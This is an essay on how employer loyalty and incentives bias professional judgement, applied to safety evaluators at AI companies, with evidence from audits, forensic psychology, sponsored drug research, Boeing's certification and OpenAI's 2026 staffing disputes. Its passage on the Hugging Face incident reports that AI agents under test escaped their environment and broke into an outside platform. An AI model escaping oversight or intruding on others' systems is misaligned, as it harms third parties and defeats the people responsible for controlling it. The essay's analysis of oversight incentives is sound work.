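Auditors are closer to Ruth's position than mock plaintiffs are, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four biggest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules left room for doubt. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

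That figure could be too low for real audits. The auditors had no actual client to lose, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". They had also just left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how that reflected on them. But Moore and his colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, and an auditor's loyalties probably matter less when the right answer is obvious.

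To find out whether money was responsible, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an adviser to each. The advisers also gave the experimenters a private valuation, which was supposed to be as impartial as possible. They earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

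Some advisers received a flat fee, some were paid according to the price their client got, and some hoped that the client would reward them with more business. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat fee and the two sides were still $5 million apart.

The advisers' judgement followed the side they were on, whether or not they earned more by favouring it, which suggests that bias is not mainly about pay. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of side and payment, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay, and only a few dollars were at stake. Money can matter when a living depends on it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately after an experiment changed who chose and paid them. The safest reading of the advisers'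 results is that a flat salary would not be enough to make Ruth neutral, since she would still work for the company.

### Forensic experts with the same files

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists rate how dangerous an offender is from an ambiguous file, much like Ruth does in her job. Experts in real trials tend to favour the side that hired them, but lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science points out in *Predicting Sexual Crime*. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* also notes that, for this reason, studies of actual cases find partiality but cannot explain it.

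Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving their participants, as Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes. They offered practising experts free training in two tools for assessing offenders if they agreed to come back a few weeks later to score case files at $100 each. When 108 of them returned, a lawyer spent 15 minutes explaining the work. He told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. Everyone then scored the same three old cases. Only four guessed that it was an experiment.

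Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on a 40-point psychopathy checklist than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were opponents in court. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of those pairings, whereas ordinary disagreement between experts would produce a gap like that in less than 3% of them. The difference between the two sides was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's discretion.

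Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 0.85, which means that the largest gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 times the standard deviation within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether both sides' scores shifted or only one side's did.

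Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Each was told that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility leaned slightly towards whoever had hired them, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the defence's experts gave more weight than the alleged victim's to evidence against the child's account. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that tried to create a bias with the same letters of instruction. The letters produced a bias in only one of them.

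The effect in Germany may have been weak because experts there must rule out every other explanation before they accept an allegation, and all three groups gave low ratings. If so, a strict rule about what to conclude when in doubt can keep a biased reading of the evidence from changing the verdict. An AI company could adopt a similar rule and treat a model as dangerous until its evaluators have ruled out the ways it might be dangerous, although Ruth would still have to decide when she had ruled them out.

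### Bias that the judge does not notice

Most people in these experiments knew taking a side could influence them, but they badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

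Professional experience did little to prevent bias. Age and years of auditing made no difference among the auditors, and the forensic experts' experience did not predict who was biased. When Murrie's team sent the forensic experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and according to Pacific Standard, older and younger experts blamed each other. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert's scores showed a bias. Some experts were therefore right to think themselves unaffected, but experts whose scores were biased also believed this.

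Telling people to be neutral has not worked well either. Spamann reminded half of his later students that they were now answering as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect. When Babcock and Loewenstein warned mock litigants about the bias, the litigants expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants fill in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with three rival explanations, a method designed for intelligence analysts, which did not help either.

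Asking the mock litigants to list the weaknesses in their own case did work. In the experiment by Babcock and colleagues, it cut the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and all but one of the 23 pairs settled. With so few pairs, the true remaining gap could easily be $10,000 or more. Still, the result fits the finding about students who learned their side late. People seem to neglect evidence against their side as they read, and they do better if something makes them go back and look for it.

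### Who pays for research

Experiments like these last an hour or two, and nobody gets hurt if the answer is wrong. Medical research provides a much larger record of professional work in which real money is at stake. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report that the product worked and about 67 would reach a favourable conclusion. Lundh's team had only four papers to pool on side effects, and the result was too uncertain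 to be useful.

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) reports a far bigger gap. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews. Of the 31 written by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Authors with industry links were therefore about seven times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. Barnes and Bero express the gap as an odds ratio of 88, after allowing for the quality of the articles and a few other differences. This number is much larger because odds compare the people who reached a conclusion with those who didn't, and the ratio becomes enormous when nearly everybody in one group agrees.

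The gap probably isn't that wide everywhere, because the tobacco industry was fighting for its survival and could seek out authors whose opinions it already knew. But there is reason to expect more bias in reviews than in drug trials, since a trial can produce results its sponsor doesn't want, while the author of a review decides what all the results add up to. Ruth's work involves both producing results and judging what they add up to.

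When Lundh and colleagues applied the standard checks for flaws in a study's methods, sponsored drug studies did no worse than the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The gap in drug research need not come from fabricated data or careless methods, because a sponsor can influence the result in other ways.

A company's incentives can influence which questions researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which has funded research into how a lack of exercise contributes to obesity. The findings may well be true, but they draw attention away from sugar. Incentives can also influence how products are compared. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one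 another favoured the sponsor's drug. A drug could therefore beat a competitor in trials its maker paid for and lose to the same competitor in trials the competitor paid for. A company can get such results without faking data, by choosing the doses, patients and measurements that suit its product.

Publication is another opportunity, because a company that runs ten studies can submit only the three whose results it likes. The last opportunity is wording. Lundh's team found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. If conclusions and results agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, a summary from Palo Alto University, describes a similar pattern in a survey of 109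 forensic evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report how many similar offenders commit another crime within five years. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred the ten-year figure, which can be just as accurate but is bound to be at least as high.

Ruth's work involves all four choices. She can fill her sixty questions with steps that the model handles badly. She can compare the model with working biologists, which will make it look weak, or with amateurs using a search engine, which will make it look strong. Her company decides which of her tests to include in its risk report, its published assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. And after an ambiguous result, she could truthfully write either that she found no clear evidence of danger or that she could not rule it out.

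### Research on technology companies

Most of the examples that Bak-Coleman and colleagues give from technology research concern Meta, the owner of Facebook. In one, the standard of proof was much stricter for possible harms than for benefits. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a finding if there was less than a 10% chance of getting such a result by luck. A team from Meta and several universities, studying the 2020 US election, found that people who had left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, a result with a 1.5% probability of arising by luck. After the team corrected for the number of effects it had looked for, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the team reported the effect as not significant, although it would have met the standard used for well-being. Correcting in this way is good practice, and different people ran the two studies,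 but the inconsistency favoured the company.

Control of the data may matter more than control of the money. During the same election project, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw, and the research's reviewers did not know about them. In an earlier project, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook and published several papers before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with a known political leaning were missing. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check against, so they could not have detected a deliberate omission any sooner.

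Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these cases to support an argument, so the cases cannot show how common such problems are. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their co-authors examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that companies had funded 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. The true share is probably higher, since they counted only papers that acknowledged the funding. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with none. Either companies influence what the field pays attention to, or they are good at picking work that it would have noticed anyway. The study did not examine whether the papers' findings favoured the companies that paid for them, which a comparison with the drug industry would need.

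Some people who study AI safety suspect that company incentives bend professional judgement. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, said that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust, and that people trust it because those companies employ the best scientists. Other interviewees also doubted the neutrality of company research, but some valued the companies' talent and their data on how people use AI. These are the opinions of a small group who mostly work in universities and have interests of their own.

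### The case against judging work by its funding

Readers often lack the information to judge a scientific work solely on its merits, as the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman believed they should. Rothman, who compared the policing of conflicts of interest to McCarthyism, argued that labelling authors by their financial ties encourages people to assess the author rather than the work. But a reader can find nothing wrong with a sponsored trial and still not know about the trial that the company didn't publish, or why it chose that dose of the competitor's drug. Lundh and colleagues did not find more flaws in sponsored studies, as they would have if the usual checks on quality could detect a sponsor's influence.

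Rothman's worry looks much stronger when applied to how heavily people discount findings because of who paid for them. Suppose the whole gap in drug research is due to bias, so that 64 out of 100 sponsored studies report that the product works when only 50 should. Then 50 of those 64 favourable results, nearly four in five, would have been favourable whoever had paid. A reader who rejects all 64 is wrong about 50 of them, while one who accepts them all is wrong about 14. The students who marked down a paid consultant almost as heavily as a fraud made the first reader's kind of error.

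Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who criticised the prejudice against researchers with industry ties, argued in *Beyond Moral Outrage*, the last of her three essays, that the costs of regulating such ties should be weighed against the benefits. The costs are easy to overlook because delayed treatments don't make the news the way corrupt researchers do. Her point applies with some force to AI, where many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are very critical of technology companies, don't want to cut academics off from them, because the companies have data that nobody else can provide.

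At least part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. A drug company tests many compounds cheaply and pays for large trials of only the most promising, so its trials should succeed more often than those of a public agency that funds whatever question seems most open. If this explained the whole gap, readers would have no reason to discount sponsored results. But it can't explain the antipsychotic trials. Two competing drugs can't both be the better one, so if each wins when its own manufacturer pays, something other than the choice of promising drugs is affecting the results. Nobody has worked out how much of the 1.27 ratio comes from better drugs and how much from bias, so the ratio is best treated as an upper limit on the average effect of sponsorship on published results.

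Sponsors can bias research by choosing whom to fund, without changing any researcher's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies once funded heart researchers whose preferred methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. Those researchers became prominent partly because of the funding. An AI company that hires mostly people who are unworried about safety biases its safety judgements in the same way.

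### Applying the evidence to an AI evaluator

Ruth has much in common with the people in these studies. Her evidence is ambiguous and, like the mock litigants, she knows which side she is on before she reads it. She also chooses many of her own methods. The forensic experts' scores moved less when they used the tool that left them less discretion, which suggests that her count of correct answers is less prone to bias than her opinion about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

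But Ruth arguably has two sides to be loyal to, while the litigants and the forensic experts each had one. Her company wants to release the model, and her team's job is to find out what is wrong with it. If 40 minutes in the role of a government lawyer can convince a law student that the government will win, two years of trying to break models might convince Ruth that they are all dangerous. These experiments don't show which loyalty would be stronger.

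The size of the effect is also hard to apply to Ruth. The forensic experts met their supposed employer for 15 minutes and earned a few hundred dollars. Ruth has worked with her colleagues for two years and has $2 million in shares, so her bias could be much larger. But her mistakes could also kill people, possibly including her, which gives her reasons to be careful that the experts lacked.

The ratios from drug research apply better to a company's risk report than to Ruth's own rating, because they combine the effects of choosing the product, designing the study, deciding whether to publish it and wording the conclusion. Ruth's employer makes several of those choices without her. Drug companies also have to satisfy regulators who can demand their data, whereas an AI company may face much less scrutiny of its tests.

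Even so, the forensic experiment allows a rough calculation. The evaluator in the earlier example has nothing at stake and misjudges 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, so 2.7% of the models she calls safe are dangerous. The calculation assumes that evaluators' readings of the same model vary along a bell curve, as the experts' scores roughly might, and that a stake moves every reading towards "safe" by half of the largest gap that Murrie's team found. It uses half because that gap was between two opposing sides, and each may have moved equally far from neutral. With such a stake, she would miss about 20% of the dangerous models and raise a false alarm over about 4% of the safe ones, and 4.9% of the models she called safe would be dangerous. If the stake moved her readings by the entire gap, that last figure would be 7.8%.

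So a bias of the size seen in forensic experts could nearly double or triple the share of dangerous models among those Ruth calls safe. Her verdict would still be much better than no verdict, since 20% of all the models are dangerous. If her team's habit of looking for trouble instead outweighs the pull of the company, and moves her readings towards "dangerous" by half the gap, only about 1.3% of the models she passes will be dangerous, but she will hold back nearly one safe model in five.

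## Checking how safety staff are themselves evaluated

Ruth could read every transcript without bias, correctly conclude that there is a 10% chance the new model is dangerous, and still keep quiet. Whether she tells management depends partly on what she expects to happen to her afterwards. Before relying on her answer, an outsider should find out who writes her performance review, what she is judged on, who can overrule or dismiss her, and what happened to the last person who objected to a launch. Most of this can be found in personnel files and meeting minutes, so it is easier to check than her state of mind.

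### How sure she has to be

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. If Ruth raises an alarm, there is a probability of 1 − p that it is false, so the expected cost of raising it is (1 − p)F. If she keeps quiet, the expected cost is pM. Raising the alarm is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

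Suppose that delaying a safe model does the public 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 99. Ruth should then speak up whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so 10% is more than enough. But her personal threshold may be very different. If a false alarm does 3 units of damage to her career and a missed danger does 1, it is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. (Only the ratio within each pair matters, so nobody has to compare damage to a career with damage to the public.) When the chance of danger is between 1% and 75%, she is better off saying nothing even though the public needs to hear from her.

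Most evaluators care about the public as well as themselves, but a little self-interest can raise the threshold a lot. If each pair of losses is scaled to add up to the same total, an evaluator's threshold is the weighted average of 1% and 75%. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to the public's losses and 10% to her own won't speak up until the chance of danger reaches 8.4%, more than eight times the level at which she should.

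The formula also assumes that a correct alarm costs her nothing. Often it will cost her as much as a false one, because a company that withholds a model may never find out whether it was dangerous. She then pays F whenever she raises an alarm, and on her own costs alone she should do so only if p is greater than F/M. With costs of 3 and 1, that would require a probability of 300%, so she would never speak. (The 5% break-even point for her shares came from the same formula.)

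An evaluator who uses the public's threshold will raise mostly false alarms. She is right to stop a launch over a 2% chance of danger, even though the model will turn out to be safe 49 times out of 50. A manager who looked only at outcomes would think she kept raising alarms needlessly. An outsider should therefore be suspicious of an evaluator who has never raised a false alarm, unless every model she examined was plainly harmless.

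### Which mistakes people notice

Missing a real danger can do less expected damage to Ruth's career than a false alarm that delays a launch (1 unit compared with 3), because the mistake may never be traced to her. Suppose that a disaster traced to her would do her 30 units of damage, ten times as much as a false alarm. A dangerous model might have a one-in-five chance of causing a visible disaster while she still works in the field, and investigators might have a one-in-six chance of tracing it to her judgement. The expected damage to her from missing the danger is then 30 × 1/5 × 1/6, which is 1.

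By contrast, everyone at the company sees a delay at once. The sales team can estimate the lost revenue, and Ruth's name is on the memo that caused the delay. If the model later helps somebody make a weapon, the police will first look for the person who made the weapon. Ruth may have changed jobs before anyone investigates the company. An inquiry would also find that the safeguards team had promised to block such requests, that a manager had accepted the remaining risk, and that four other people had signed the same form as Ruth.

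The pattern can be reversed in other institutions. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that officials at the US drug regulator have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from holding back a good one. Newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one don't know that it would have saved them. A government evaluator of AI could likewise be too quick to raise alarms. Working out the threshold for raising an alarm in a particular job requires asking what people in that job get blamed for.

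### What her performance review counts

Ruth's managers can reward only the work they can see. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer pays her according to imperfect measures of the results. She adds effort to a task until the extra reward no longer makes up for the extra strain. If the tasks compete for her attention, a bonus for a task the employer measures draws her effort away from the others, because every hour she gives them is an hour she could have spent earning the bonus.

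Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer who cannot measure an important task at all may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the tasks it can measure. This works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus. For example, schoolteachers might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

Ruth's team can finish the sixty-question test on schedule, and any manager can confirm that it did. It can also spend the time looking for dangers that nobody has written a question about, which may produce nothing for months. If her review gives credit for completed evaluations, she has a reason to run the sixty questions and stop there. Her report would look thorough, and its readers couldn't tell that the team had skipped the search for other dangers.

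There is some direct evidence that workers behave this way. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain, List and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 126 workers in Chinese factories received a bonus for producing more. Workers whose basic pay was a flat wage produced much more, but quality fell sharply. For those whose basic pay already depended on output, the bonus raised output slightly and did not affect quality. Factory work is very different from evaluating AI, though Ruth also has a flat salary as well as her shares.

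Rewarding safety staff for the number of dangers they find would create another bad incentive, since they could report dozens of trivial ones. Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. On their analysis, an engineer who has to meet production deadlines and also judge whether the product is safe, as many at Boeing did, has a badly designed job.

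### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has long relied on others for much of the checking. From the 1950s it appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who examined designs on its behalf and reported to it directly. In 2005 it created a system for delegating the work to whole companies instead, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. From then on Boeing selected the engineers who would act for the FAA, whom it called authorised representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. Many of them also did ordinary engineering work for Boeing, and they were supposed to set aside their loyalty to the company when deciding whether a design met the rules. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500.

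Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the aircraft, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

That same month, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and it had the results two years before the first crash. A whistleblower later gave them to the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, whose staff published them in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Official complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common the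 pressure was, because many people who felt it would not have complained.

The House committee's staff also found cases in which authorised representatives had failed to act for the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a pilot would react within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more work on certification and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed that the company could describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

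The representatives worked for Boeing managers who had strong reasons to keep to the schedule and avoid new training requirements. The managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, published in October 2019 by an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on the engineers who had certified the MAX. It recommended that these engineers be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

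A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue. It is also unclear whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault, since the FAA had its own weaknesses. The House committee's staff described disputes over other safety issues in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Having the government employ every certifier would therefore not have guaranteed that managers listened to them.

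The aftermath of the MAX crashes shows how seldom individuals are penalized for missing a danger. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Its chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An engineer who had delayed the MAX in 2016 over a suspicion about one sensor would have been much easier to identify than the people who missed the danger.

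Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since the start of 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new person a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. The law also lets the FAA fine supervisors at makers of large aircraft who interfere with these employees. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning them duties that conflict with their FAA work, which is the kind of competing-task problem Holmström and Milgrom analysed.

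These changes seem to have helped, but only partly. In 2021, before all of them had taken effect, FAA officials questioned 32 members of Boeing's unit, and about a third reported pressure or other obstacles to their independence. In February 2024, a panel of experts that Congress had asked for in the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that help determine who is laid off. The panel also found that employees hesitated to report safety concerns, partly because the managers who investigated a report might also control the pay and discipline of the employee who made it.

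The FAA now has a say in who becomes a certifier at Boeing, but Boeing still decides how much that person earns. Anyone checking an AI company should ask who appoints its safety staff and who sets their pay. A company could let an independent committee appoint a safety reviewer and still leave her next pay rise to the executive whose launch she had delayed.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish a fair amount about who can overrule an evaluator. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In both cases, at least one decision-maker was also responsible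 for the company's commercial success.

Much less is public about how AI companies evaluate their safety staff. No leading company has published its criteria for reviewing and promoting them, or released a survey like Boeing's. Outsiders do not know who writes the reviews, whether meeting a launch date counts in an evaluator's favour, or how many of the people who advised a delay were later promoted. Without this information, they cannot tell whether the companies' practices are good or bad.

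An outsider with some leverage, such as a regulator or a large customer, could ask Ruth's company how often its evaluators had advised a delay in the past two years, how often management had agreed, and how many of those evaluators still worked there. Even small numbers can be informative. Suppose that a fifth of all staff leave within two years, but three of the four people who advised a delay have left. If advising a delay made no difference to whether people left, the chance of losing at least three of the four would be less than 3%. The company might not have pushed them out, because people who object to a launch may already be unhappy. Either way, only one of the remaining evaluators has advised a delay in that time.

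One case of employees being overruled has become public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that October. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time.

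If that account is right, the executives preferred the task they could measure. They could see whether a model shipped on time, but they couldn't have seen a break-in that better monitoring prevented. The two employees also turned out to be right, which people who raise an alarm rarely get to show. Their next performance reviews would be better evidence of OpenAI's incentives than any published framework.

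### Disbanded safety teams

Companies can also change an evaluator's position by reorganising her team, as OpenAI has done many times. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had left. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

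The Preparedness team, whose job was to work out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, has also had an unsettled history. OpenAI moved its first head to other work in July 2024, and his successor later left the team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and both sides say that senior staff now lead the work on particular subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says that these people all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that the team still exists.

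Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president that July.

A merger of this kind can have advantages. Safety staff who sit with researchers may hear about a new training method months before a separate department would, and they may find it easier to get a problem fixed. The reorganisations are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted less safety work, but they do change who rates the evaluators. An executive in charge of both research and safety will be reviewing people who can slow down research, where results are easy to see, for the sake of safety, where they mostly are not.

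Splitting a team by subject can also leave nobody assessing the overall risk, as when Ruth and the safeguards team each approved a launch by relying on the other. Somebody whose job was to combine the two judgements could have caught the mistake. If Jain or her staff combine judgements in this way at OpenAI, the missing team may not matter much.

Repeated reorganisation probably affects who stays. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. He also said that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Mrinank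 Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) notes that their reasons varied. If the people who leave are those most willing to raise an alarm on thin evidence, the remaining staff will, on average, require more evidence to raise one, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had tested whether models behave as their developers intend and had helped with the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments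 that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI says it investigated and found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the company has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it.

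In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny doing anything outside their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

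Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. He says board members and top executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email, which the executive had given her so that she could help with recruiting. She says that she later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information for a news article about a kind of model that is harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to limit such models.

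The House Democrats' letter includes a detail that might help OpenAI's case. According to Constantin, the company reportedly dismissed the three after it checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but these messages make it harder for an employer to establish what somebody shared and for an employee to prove that she shared nothing confidential. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what information the three had passed on and why that was a reason to dismiss them.

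An employer can have a good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, and may be unable to publish the details without revealing those secrets. But a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome safety staff could give the same explanation. The best way to tell these cases apart would be to compare the three with employees who had handled information in a similar way for other purposes, such as recruiting or selling to a customer, but no such comparison is public. If OpenAI had only warned those other employees, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

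Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) are among the critics of the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, they argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward because Altman had, less than three weeks before, endorsed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Still, a promise to give evaluators access on agreed terms does not allow each employee to decide what to tell them. Turner, Scorah and Koch also have a stake in the issue, since they write partly as people who help AI whistleblowers.

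OpenAI's motive matters a great deal for judging its executives but less for deciding how far to trust the evaluators who still work there, because their thresholds depend on what they think will happen to them. If Ruth worked at OpenAI and believed the researchers, she might double her estimate of how much raising an alarm would harm her, from 3 units to 6. Her personal threshold would then rise from 75% to 86%, even if the researchers were mistaken about why they had lost their jobs. OpenAI could lower it again by explaining which rule each of them broke, because she would then know how to object without breaking it. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations.

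Staff who had been at OpenAI for a few years might also remember April 2024, when the company dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the company's side. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, a claim Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner also said the company told him it was dismissing him, instead of warning him again, because of the memo. The leak OpenAI cited was mainly a document of safety ideas he had shared with outside researchers for comment. As in 2026, OpenAI objected to how an employee had handled information, and the employee thought he was being punished for raising a concern.

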